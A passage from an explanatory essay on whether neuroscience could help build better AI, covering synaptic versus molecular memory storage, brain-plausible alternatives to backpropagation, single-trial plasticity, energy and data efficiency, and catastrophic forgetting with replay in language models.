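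Only 12.1% of the engram researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, even though the surveyors paid people to take part. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in whether preserved brains keep their memories. The results are still good evidence that the synaptic theory is the majority view and that many neuroscientists reject it or are unsure.

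### How much a brain could store

The two theories lead to very different estimates of the brain's capacity. The best-known estimate for synapses comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015). Bartol, Bromer and colleagues looked for places in rat hippocampus where one neuron's fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses should have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them in size shows how imprecisely the brain controls synapse size.

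The pairs were almost identical. The typical variation within a pair was 8.3% of the average size, while the largest spines in the sample were about 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as different if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. By that standard each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it, and about 26 such steps cover the whole range:

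number of sizes = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26

A synapse with 26 possible states could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. If a human brain has 100 trillion such synapses, they would hold about 470 trillion bits, which is about 59 terabytes.

That figure depends on several uncertain assumptions. It applies measurements of 17 pairs of synapses from three rats to every synapse in the human brain. Published counts of human synapses vary widely, according to *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024). A synapse carries the full 4.7 bits only if all 26 sizes are equally common, but small spines were far more common than large ones. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states gives only an upper limit, because a network of neurons cannot necessarily retrieve everything that an ideal observer could read.

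The estimate also leaves out information in the pattern of connections. If each synapse could have formed on any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron would add about 10 bits per synapse. The table compares this with other assumptions, including an invented figure for RNA.

| Illustration: what holds the information | Total for one brain |
|---|---|
| Synapses that are only weak or strong (1 bit each) | 12.5 terabytes |
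| Synapses with 26 sizes (4.7 bits each) | 59 terabytes |
| Synapses with 26 sizes and 1,000 possible partners (14.7 bits each) | 184 terabytes |
| A million nucleotides of RNA in each of 86 billion neurons | 21,500 terabytes |

On the molecular theory, neurons would need very little RNA to match the storage capacity of the synapses. About 2,700 nucleotides per neuron would hold 59 terabytes in total, and many ordinary RNA molecules are longer than that. From the energy figures that Gershman cites, storing a bit in a synapse takes roughly 4,000 times as much energy as storing it in RNA. This shows that RNA would be a good place to keep memories, but nobody knows how much of it, if any, neurons use for that purpose, so the molecular theory has no estimate comparable to the 59 terabytes.

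### What an AI designer could do with the answer

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can hold new facts only in its context, the text of the current conversation. If a user mentions that her office has moved to Leeds, the model can use that fact straight away but loses it when the conversation ends, unless another program saves it.

If memories lie in synaptic strengths, AI already stores knowledge, in its weights, in roughly the way the brain does. A designer would then concentrate on changing the weights during use, so that the model could learn new facts without damaging its existing knowledge. If Tonegawa's laboratory is right and memories lie in which cells connect, a designer might let the network add and remove connections as well as adjust their weights.

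If Gallistel is right, a designer could give each unit a small memory that stores an exact number. Updating the office address would then require a change in only one place. Gershman's theory suggests combining an editable store of facts with a network that learns to use them quickly, and training both on the same measure of error.

Engineers can choose between these designs without waiting for neuroscientists. Many AI products already save notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations, a crude version of a separate store for facts. Knowing how the brain stores memories would be most valuable if the obvious designs all failed, or worked only with some detail nobody would think to try. Even then, engineers who knew where the brain keeps a memory would still not know how it determines what to change when it learns.

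## What is not known about how the brain learns and computes

A tennis serve depends on a vast number of synapses, and when the ball goes into the net, most of them did not cause the error. Working out which connections to change, and by how much, is called credit assignment. Artificial neural networks do it with an algorithm called backpropagation. How the brain does it is unknown, as *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* acknowledges before proposing its own model.

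### One error and two connections

The smallest network with this problem has two connections in a row. The first multiplies the input by 0.5 and passes the result to a middle unit. The second multiplies the middle unit's value by 2 to give the output. An input of 1 becomes 0.5 at the middle unit and 1 at the output. Suppose the correct output is 2. A common measure of error is half the square of the difference, which here is ½ × (2 − 1)² = 0.5.

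To reduce the error, a program calculates a gradient for each weight, meaning the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases:

gradient for the second weight = −(target − output) × middle value = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

gradient for the first weight = −(target − output) × second weight × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both gradients are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the error, and a small change to the first weight has four times the effect of the same change to the second. If the program subtracts from each weight a tenth of its gradient, the first rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 2 to 2.05. The output then rises from 1 to about 1.44.

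The gradient for the first weight includes the second weight, because the first connection affects the output only through the second. If the second weight were −2, the output would be −1 and the first weight would have to fall instead of rise. Backpropagation therefore starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying by each weight on the way. In a network with 100 layers, the correction to a connection in the first layer depends on weights in all 99 later layers.

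### Why backpropagation does not fit the brain

A computer keeps every weight in memory, so it can look up the weights in later layers. A synapse has access only to nearby information, such as arriving signals, the activity of the receiving neuron and the surrounding chemicals. Neuroscientists know of no way for it to read the strength of synapses further along. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain that a chemical message travelling back along the neuron's own fibre would not solve the problem, because such messages move orders of magnitude more slowly than the signals going forward.

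Errors could instead travel through separate neurons that carry signals backwards. The brain has many such return connections, but backpropagation would require each one to be exactly as strong as the corresponding forward connection, and neuroscientists don't believe the brain's connections match that precisely.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning methods, describes further mismatches between backpropagation and the brain. Backpropagation cannot start until the forward calculation has finished, and it needs a stored record of every unit's activity. To learn from a sequence, it must go back through the whole sequence step by step. Neurons also communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, for which the usual gradient does not exist.

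All of these objections concern backpropagation as computers run it. The brain might still arrive at similar corrections in another way.

### Learning from random feedback

Lillicrap and his colleagues found that the return connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through connections with fixed random strengths.

The two-connection network shows how this can work even when the random feedback starts out wrong. Suppose the feedback strength is −1 when backpropagation would use 2. The first weight moves in the wrong direction, from 0.5 down through zero, and the output falls from 1 to about −1.7, further from the target of 2. But once the first weight is negative, the ordinary rule for the second weight pushes it down until it is negative too. The product of the two weights is then positive, and if the steps are small, the network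 reaches the target with weights of about −2.4 and −0.8. The feedback has not changed, but the second weight now has the same sign as the feedback, so the errors passed back move the first weight in the right direction.

Lillicrap and colleagues tested feedback alignment by training a network to recognize handwritten digits. The network misread 2.1% of them, compared with 2.4% for a network trained with backpropagation. Feedback alignment still matched backpropagation after they randomly removed half of the forward and feedback connections.

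Feedback alignment did much worse on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in the 2012 image-recognition contest, achieving only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy according to the survey by Al Mubasher and Awad. Later methods made up most of the difference by letting the feedback connections learn. One of them, Kolen–Pollack learning, changes each forward connection and its feedback partner by the same amount and shrinks both slightly at every step. If the two start at 2 and −1 and shrink by 1% each time, the difference between them falls from 3 to about 0.02 after 500 steps. The table gives ImageNet results for convolutional networks with 50 layers (ResNet-50) and 18 layers (ResNet-18).

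| Learning method | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Product Feedback Alignment (better version) | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |

These results seriously weaken the argument that brains cannot use anything like backpropagation because they lack exact copies of their forward connections. But the results are not evidence that brains use such a method, since all the networks were artificial and still depended on an error calculated at the output.

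### Error signals in the cortex

Predictive coding is a theory in which one layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons signal the difference between the prediction and the actual activity.

In the two-connection network, suppose something holds the output at its target of 2. The middle unit shifts from 0.5 to 0.9, where the errors on its two sides balance. That is 0.4 above the value the first connection predicts. The second connection predicts an output of 1.8, which is 0.2 too low. Each connection changes in proportion to the error at its far end multiplied by the signal it carries, so the first rises by 0.4 units and the second by 0.18. Backpropagation would also increase both, but in a different ratio. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz proved in 2017 that the two methods give the same corrections under certain conditions.

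Each connection can change using only nearby information, but the network has to settle first, which takes time. In the classic version of the theory, the error also reaches the middle unit through a copy of the forward weight, so this version still has the problem of matching connections.

Experiments offer some support for error neurons. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from people, monkeys, mice and birds in which neurons respond to a mismatch between what the animal expects and perceives. In the cortex, many of these neurons seem to lie in the upper layers. Max and his colleagues simulated a cortex in which such neurons send corrections to neurons in a deeper layer, and the simulated cortex learned without separate phases for acting and learning. But a response to surprise might direct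 attention instead, and the recordings alone cannot show that the brain uses it to correct particular synapses.

A recent experiment in mice comes closer. Individual corrections are hard to look for because nobody knows what each neuron contributes to an ordinary skill, or therefore what its correction should be. Mark Harnett's laboratory got around this by inventing a skill, MIT reported in March 2026. The researchers chose eight to ten neurons in each mouse and connected them to a display through a brain–computer interface. The mouse got a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

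The researchers watched the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The dendrites received opposite kinds of signals depending on whether the neuron needed to become more or less active. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from signals tailored to individual neurons.

The experiment is strong evidence because the researchers knew the right correction for every neuron they had chosen. But it does not explain the hardest part of credit assignment, which is how the mouse's brain identified the few neurons, among millions, that controlled the reward. It also does not show how the brain calculated the signals or whether they passed through several layers, as in backpropagation.

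### Dopamine and surprise

The brain also has a much cruder teaching signal. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After the monkeys learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light instead, and the juice caused no extra firing. If the light came on but no juice followed, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice was due.

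Temporal-difference learning predicts this pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey does not expect it, the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1. Once the light has made the monkey expect the juice, the error is 1 at the light, 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives and 0 − 1 = −1 if it does not. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Schultz made the connection in a well-known 1997 paper. Researchers still dispute this interpretation. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a different rule, in which an animal that has received a reward looks back for what probably caused it.

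On either account, dopamine alone is a poor solution to credit assignment, because it spreads to large groups of neurons and sends them all much the same signal. Suppose 1,000 connections each vary at random, and each raises or lowers the reward by 1 unit. The combined effect of the other 999 is typically about 32 units, which hides the effect of any one connection. A learner would have to average over about 1,000 attempts to reduce this noise to the size of a single connection's effect. With a million connections, it would need about a million attempts.

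Combining dopamine with more specific signals could help. In Eugene Izhikevich's 2007 model, each synapse keeps a brief chemical record of its recent activity, so a reward that comes seconds later strengthens only the synapses that were active. But *Diffusing Blame* (2026) notes that nobody has demonstrated such methods with deep networks on standard tests of continuous movement.

### A cell that changes after one event

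For decades, neuroscientists mostly studied forms of plasticity that require two neurons to be active within a few hundredths of a second of each other, usually over many repetitions. This is hard to reconcile with everyday learning. An animal that finds food at the end of a path may need to remember which turn it took several seconds earlier, and it may have only one chance to learn this.

Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, found a form of synaptic plasticity that works over several seconds. They recorded from single neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, while mice ran laps on a treadmill. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. The researchers watched previously silent neurons for plateau potentials, which are unusually long electrical events in a neuron's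 dendrites. When a plateau occurred naturally, or when the researchers triggered it several times, the neuron began to fire at around that place on later laps. With natural plateaus, this took an average of only 1.4 laps.

The faster the mice ran during the plateau laps, the longer the stretch of track to which their neurons later responded, as expected if the learning rule links events over seconds rather than milliseconds. A rule that reaches back 3 seconds would cover 60 centimetres of track for a mouse running at 20 centimetres a second, and 120 centimetres at twice that speed. A rule that links events within 20 milliseconds would cover less than a centimetre at either speed.

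Bittner and colleagues reproduced the effect in slices of mouse brain. Five times, they stimulated a neuron's inputs and produced a plateau. When the two coincided, the neuron's response to those inputs roughly tripled. The inputs also grew stronger if they were active almost 4 seconds before the plateau or more than 2 seconds after it.

Other laboratories have since found similar effects. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single CA1 neurons at chosen places in a virtual environment, and the neurons kept responding to those places afterwards. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, initially silent neurons in mice learning a track abruptly gained a preferred place in a single lap, after an average of about 23 laps of silence.

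Researchers suspect that recently active synapses carry a chemical tag that lasts for several seconds, and that the plateau strengthens the tagged ones. That would explain how a neuron selects which inputs to strengthen. But the brain also has to determine which neurons should have a plateau. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* treats the timing of the signals that cause plateaus as roughly random. If that is right, the process quickly records an experience in a more or less arbitrary set of neurons, but doesn't identify which neurons caused a mistake. Bittner and her colleagues speculate instead that rewards, punishments or unfamiliar events make plateaus more likely, which would give the process a larger role in credit assignment.

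Daniel Dombeck, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, warns against claiming too much in Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026). His laboratory found this type of plasticity in some hippocampal cells but not in others. Some evidence suggests it also occurs in the neocortex, but *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (Kampa and Maffei, 2026) still lists whether it operates beyond CA1 among the central questions for the coming years.

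### How much one neuron does

Real neurons do more than add up their inputs, although theories of learning usually treat them as simple units that do only that. According to Quanta Magazine, a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that only signals how far the animal's body has stretched.

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured the complexity of a single neuron by training artificial networks to imitate a simulated neuron from a rat's cortex. The simulation was detailed, with thousands of synapses spread over the neuron's branches. The networks had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated neuron would fire. Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

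If each neuron computes as much as a small deep network, a brain has much more computing power than a count of its neurons suggests. But the number of layers needed to imitate a neuron also depends on the kind of network. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the original network. They did this by giving their model units that hold information for different lengths of time.

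Nobody knows how much of a neuron's complexity helps the brain learn or compute. The complexity that makes a neuron hard to imitate may not be useful. A network would need many layers to predict exactly how a dropped cup of coffee will splash, yet nobody would use the splash to do calculations. To find out how much of the neuron's complexity is useful, researchers would have to show that a brain or an artificial network learns or performs better because of it.

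### The worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons, and John White and his colleagues published an almost complete map of their connections in 1986. If a wiring diagram were enough to explain a nervous system, this worm's should have been the first to be explained.

The map of the worm's wiring has not been enough, partly because it shows which neurons touch but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason was that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch, and a map of connections omits these routes.

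Worm simulations have improved. In December 2024 a team led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, which joins a model of 136 neurons to a simulated body with muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. However, the map of connections between neurons was not enough to produce this behaviour, and the team had to adjust the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and one main behaviour, whereas a real worm also lays eggs, sleeps and learns to avoid smells it associates with illness.

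In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of part of the fruit fly's visual system and used backpropagation to set the unknown connection strengths by training it to detect motion. The model then predicted many responses that other laboratories had measured in real flies. In this case, the wiring map became informative once the researchers assumed that the circuit's purpose was to detect motion.

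### Neuroscience on a computer chip

The methods of neuroscience are hard to judge on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried them on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers, as it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the connections of all 3,510 transistors and a complete record of their activity, far more than anyone has for a brain.

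One standard method is to damage part of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, and in 1,560 the chip could not run any of the games. Disabling some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game. Each of these transistors forms part of a simple circuit, for example one that adds two digits, which that game needed and the others did not. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong were "Donkey Kong transistors", specific to that game.

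Other methods were no better. The researchers compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen and found some strong relationships, though the transistors did not directly control brightness. They also found patterns in the whole chip's activity that reflected real features, such as its clock signal, but they could recognise these only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in order.

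The experiment refutes the idea that enough data alone will explain a system, which supports Gershman's argument that researchers need a theory before they can find principles in measurements. A neuroscientist can still fairly object that brains differ from chips. A brain usually survives the loss of one neuron, while disabling one transistor can stop a processor. Neurons also process sights, sounds and movements, so their activity may relate to the outside world more directly than a transistor's does. The methods have also produced findings in real brains, including place cells and the dopamine signal.

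### Whether brains compute

Jonas and Kording assumed that a brain processes information in some sense, as a chip does. Other researchers question this, and the matter is far from settled. In December 2026, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) whether "computation" should describe brain activity at all.

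Whether the brain computes depends on what "compute" means. In a narrow sense, to compute is to turn one string of symbols into another by following explicit rules, as the imaginary machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 does. Neurons probably don't do this. In a broad sense, anything computes if its physical states change in a way that matches a mathematical function. Brains certainly do that, but so does a cooling cup of tea, so the claim tells us very little about brains.

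The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a well-known alternative in 1995, using the governor of a steam engine as his example. Two weights on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve, which slows the engine down. Another device could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating how far to move the valve. The governor doesn't go through these steps, because the speed, the arms and the valve all affect each other continuously. Van Gelder suggested that minds may work more like the governor, and that they are best described by equations for how quantities change together over time.

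If he is right, neuroscientists who look for symbols and stored instructions in the brain may be looking for the wrong things. AGI could still be possible on a computer, because a computer can calculate what a governor will do as accurately as an engineer needs.

Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, makes the stronger claim that mathematicians deliberately made the theory of computability narrower than human thought, and that devices able to replicate us would need a new kind of computing. She argues this partly on the grounds that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is a true statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Mathematicians prove it by adding stronger axioms about infinite sets. But a programmer can give a computer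 those axioms too, so the example does not show that people can do something computers cannot. Establishing her claim would require finding a process in the brain that no computer could even approximate and that affects what people can do.

### Which answers would help to build AI

AI developers don't need to know how the brain manages without reading later weights, because their programs can read them. Nor do they need to solve the problem with all-or-nothing pulses, because most artificial networks don't use them. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, said in 2023 that it might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. A complete simulation of the worm would be a great achievement in biology, but it would not obviously help anyone build a better language model. The dispute over computation would matter to AI only if something like Kirkpatrick's claim were true,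 and in that case even a full account of the brain would not lead to AGI on ordinary computers.

Knowing how the brain assigns credit with only local information could be more useful, because it might make learning more efficient. Backpropagation has to store every layer's activity until the error comes back, and move large amounts of data between memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and keep memory next to the circuits that use it, avoid much of that movement. Some can already adjust their own connections, but only by local rules that have not worked well for large networks. As Al Mubasher and Awad explain, engineers therefore usually train large networks for these chips on ordinary graphics processors and transfer them afterwards.

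Researchers test local rules on chips that suit backpropagation, so these rules face the kind of hardware luck that Hooker described. Al Mubasher and Awad say they would change their view that local rules do not scale if one matched backpropagation on the whole of ImageNet, or on a language model of GPT's size, with a similar amount of computing power.

The brain's handling of delays may also be worth copying. A method called e-prop uses records of recent activity at each synapse, much like the proposed chemical tags, so that a network can learn as events happen instead of going back through them afterwards. Networks trained with it have learned to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though not quite as well as those trained with backpropagation.

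Behavioural timescale plasticity has the most direct connection to a known weakness of AI, because it lets a network store something after a single experience. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* reproduces this with artificial synapses that are either weak or strong, and the network can recall a whole pattern from part of it. Computers can store patterns easily, but continual learning is harder, and a rule for one region of the hippocampus may be only part of how the brain does it.

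## Whether the brain could teach current AI what it lacks

Continual learning is one of several weaknesses of AI that neuroscientists think the brain could help to fix. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation held a workshop on these weaknesses with about seventy researchers and programme managers. In the resulting paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that current AI interacts poorly with the physical world, learns in a way that leaves it brittle, and uses a great deal of energy and data. They think scaling alone is unlikely to close any of these three gaps.

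Anthony Zador also led the 2022 white paper on NeuroAI, and the new paper asks funders to support the field, so its authors have a stake in the argument. But the gaps in current AI are easy to see. No robot, for example, can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make an omelette. It is harder to show that knowing how brains handle such tasks would improve an artificial system, and by more than engineers could improve it without that knowledge.

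### Bodies and prediction

For AI that acts in the physical world, Zador and colleagues propose designing a robot's body and controller together, as evolution did with animals' bodies and nervous systems. A fly's visual system is suited to the way the scene moves when the fly turns. Tendons store and release energy as an animal runs, so its nervous system has less to control. Most robots, by contrast, are rigid, and separate teams usually design their hardware and software.

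There is good evidence that better bodies help. In 2005 Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and their colleagues described a two-legged robot whose legs swung largely under their own weight. Per unit of weight and distance, it used about a sixteenth of the energy they estimated for ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot. But it could do little except walk on level ground, and its design came from the mechanics of walking, not from research on brains.

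The other proposal is that AI should learn by predicting the results of its own actions, as the brain may do. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a recent example that Yann LeCun also worked on. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen if a robot takes a given action. A model that stops learning after training will keep misjudging a box that is heavier than expected. The NYU team's model responds to such errors while planning.

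This resembles what many neuroscientists think the brain does, though Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence for predictive coding is contested. Engineers have corrected predictions with new measurements since at least 1960, when Rudolf Kálmán published the filter that helped navigate the Apollo spacecraft. The successes the workshop paper lists, such as legged robots that cross natural terrain and drones that race at champion level, came from reinforcement learning, which owes little to recent neuroscience.

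### Energy

Training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to Zador and colleagues. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the same energy could power one brain for about 285,000 years, or nearly 16,000 brains from birth to age 18.

This comparison is unfair to AI because a company trains a model once and then copies it, while every person has to learn from scratch. Spread over a million users, training takes 50 kilowatt-hours per user, which a brain uses in about 15 weeks. Answering their questions takes additional energy. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of training. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 50 gigawatt-hours cost $5 million, while Zador and colleagues put the total at hundreds of millions.

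They trace the brain's efficiency partly to sparsity: only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. They contrast this with transformers, which they say use billions of parameters at every step, whatever the input. That is no longer true of many large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because a small network inside it selects which parts to run. This design, called a mixture of experts, dates from 1991, and developers adopted it to save money.

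Other savings have come from better algorithms. If developers kept halving the computing power they need every nine months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, the energy for training would fall 16,000-fold in about ten and a half years, even with no improvement in chips. Nobody knows whether that rate will last. But a system could use as much electricity as a town and still be an AGI, so energy can hold AGI back only if it makes the necessary experiments too expensive.

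### The words a child hears

Children in the United States hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a typical figure for English, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child has heard.

But the child and the model don't learn the same things. Qwen3 covers more than a hundred languages, along with programming, law and medicine. To compare sample efficiency, researchers have to hold the skill constant. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest first held in 2023, did this by limiting teams to 100 million words or fewer and testing their models on grammar and language understanding. The best entries beat models trained on trillions of words on these tests. The winners used an improved transformer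 and went over the text many times. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple sentences, mostly without success.

A machine can learn a lot about language from as many words as a child encounters, and the methods that worked best did not copy how children learn. But these small models could not explain a joke or learn a card game from two minutes of instruction, both of which a 13-year-old can do.

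Children also learn from what they see. LeCun has estimated that about 10¹⁵ bytes pass through a child's optic nerves in the first four years. At 6 bytes a word, Qwen3's text comes to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so by this measure the child has had about six times as much data as the model. Much of the visual data is repetitive, since one second of looking at a wall is nearly the same as the next. More importantly, children born blind learn to talk and reason well without it, so sight probably explains only part of children's efficiency.

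### What evolution could have passed on

A baby's brain starts with structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which might count as prior training.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), Zador pointed out that very little of this training can be passed on in detail. The human genome has about 3 billion units, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Picking one neuron out of about 100 billion takes some 37 bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections:

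100 trillion × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A full list of connections would therefore be about 600,000 times too big for the genome. Genes can encode only general rules, such as which types of neuron connect to each other. The code that sets up a network before training is thus a better analogy for what a baby inherits than a trained model's weights are.

This is one of the stronger arguments for the neuroscience side. If less than a gigabyte of genetic instructions can build a brain that learns so much from so few words, then whatever makes people efficient learners is compact, and engineers could use it if they knew it. However, short instructions can still be extremely hard to find. These evolved through trial and error across an immense number of animals, and neuroscientists would have to work them out from the finished brain or from genes that also do many other jobs.

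Some evidence suggests that the approach helps artificial networks. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and others imitated the genome by compressing the weights of several networks by orders of magnitude. Networks rebuilt from the compressed version could do nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own, and on complex problems they were also better at learning new tasks. But the compressed rules came from ordinary training, and nobody has yet read such rules from a real brain and used them to make a language model learn from less text.

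### Why networks forget

When a neural network learns something new, it often loses what it had learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main reason developers can't simply let a model keep training on its conversations.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. In the old task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct output is 2, which the network produces. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Training on the new task raises *a* to 3 but leaves *b* at 1, because the second input is 0. The network now outputs 4 on the old task instead of 2.

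The network could have learned the second task without forgetting the first. With *a* at 3 and *b* at −1, it would have answered both questions correctly, and it would have found these values if training had alternated between the two tasks. Mixing old examples with new ones in this way is called replay. It works only if the network has enough weights to fit both tasks. If *a* were the only weight, it would have to be 2 for one task and 3 for the other.

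### A fast hippocampus and a slow cortex

The best-known account of how the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus records single events quickly and keeps similar ones apart, while the cortex slowly learns what many events have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which gradually combines them with what it has already learned.

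The theory drew heavily on AI research. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks in 1989, and McClelland and his colleagues later used the successes and failures of such networks to explain why the brain might need two systems. Replay's success in AI is therefore good evidence for their theory, but weaker evidence that AI researchers needed neuroscience to discover replay.

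Replay works very well in small language models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to do a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, the model lost each skill as it learned the next. It lost none of them when the researchers mixed in examples of earlier tasks that a frozen copy of the model had generated, so they didn't need to store old data.

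They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to write code in a language for designing chips. Given nothing but the marker that begins a text, the model produced passages much like its original training data, including the start of an essay on Cinderella. The researchers penalised it for changing its predictions on such passages:

total error = error on the new task + *λ* × change in predictions on the replayed text

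Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The model learned the new language and still scored almost as well as before on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replay also let the researchers train small models quickly without much forgetting. According to the theory, the cortex has to learn slowly to avoid such forgetting.

Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it little spare capacity. When they then taught it more Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model with plenty of spare capacity could improve without that loss. Developers train some small commercial models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. A child's brain, by contrast, has about a million synapses for every word heard by the age of 13. Most of those synapses do other things, but people may forget less partly because their brains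 are so large for the amount of language they learn.

*Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), also divides learning into fast and slow parts, citing the different speeds of human learning as inspiration. The slow part is the model's weights, which reinforcement learning adjusts. The fast part is a set of written instructions, which another program revises after reading what went wrong. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning alone. The ceilings are estimates of the accuracy each method would eventually reach.

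| Task | Reduction in training steps needed to match reinforcement learning's best | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, fast and slow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program will output | 3.0 times | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several documents | 3.0 times | 17.3% | 25.0% |

The combined method also did better when the researchers changed the task every 200 steps. On the second of three tasks, it reached 39.8%, while reinforcement learning alone never got above 21.1%. These gains are useful, but Tiwari and colleagues matched the methods by training steps, which doesn't account for the computing power used to revise the instructions. The design also owes little to neuroscience, since people already know from keeping notebooks that some things are better written down than memorised.

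Some systems imitate the brain more closely. *NeuroSynth* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system modelled on how the hippocampus and cortex consolidate memories. Its results suggest that this may help a program learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *ARROW* (2026) applies replay to world models and explores ways to avoid storing millions of past observations. Neuroscientists have not worked out how the brain chooses which of a day's events to replay, and engineers might learn more from that part of the theory.

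### Context, notes and retraining

Most companies avoid forgetting by putting past experience into the model's context instead of its weights. Zador and colleagues call this a workaround for a flaw in the architecture, because the model itself learns nothing. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor who co-founded Devotion AI Labs, mainly blames how companies design and deploy AI systems and does not think the architecture is necessarily at fault, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). His company sells a product that works alongside existing models, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

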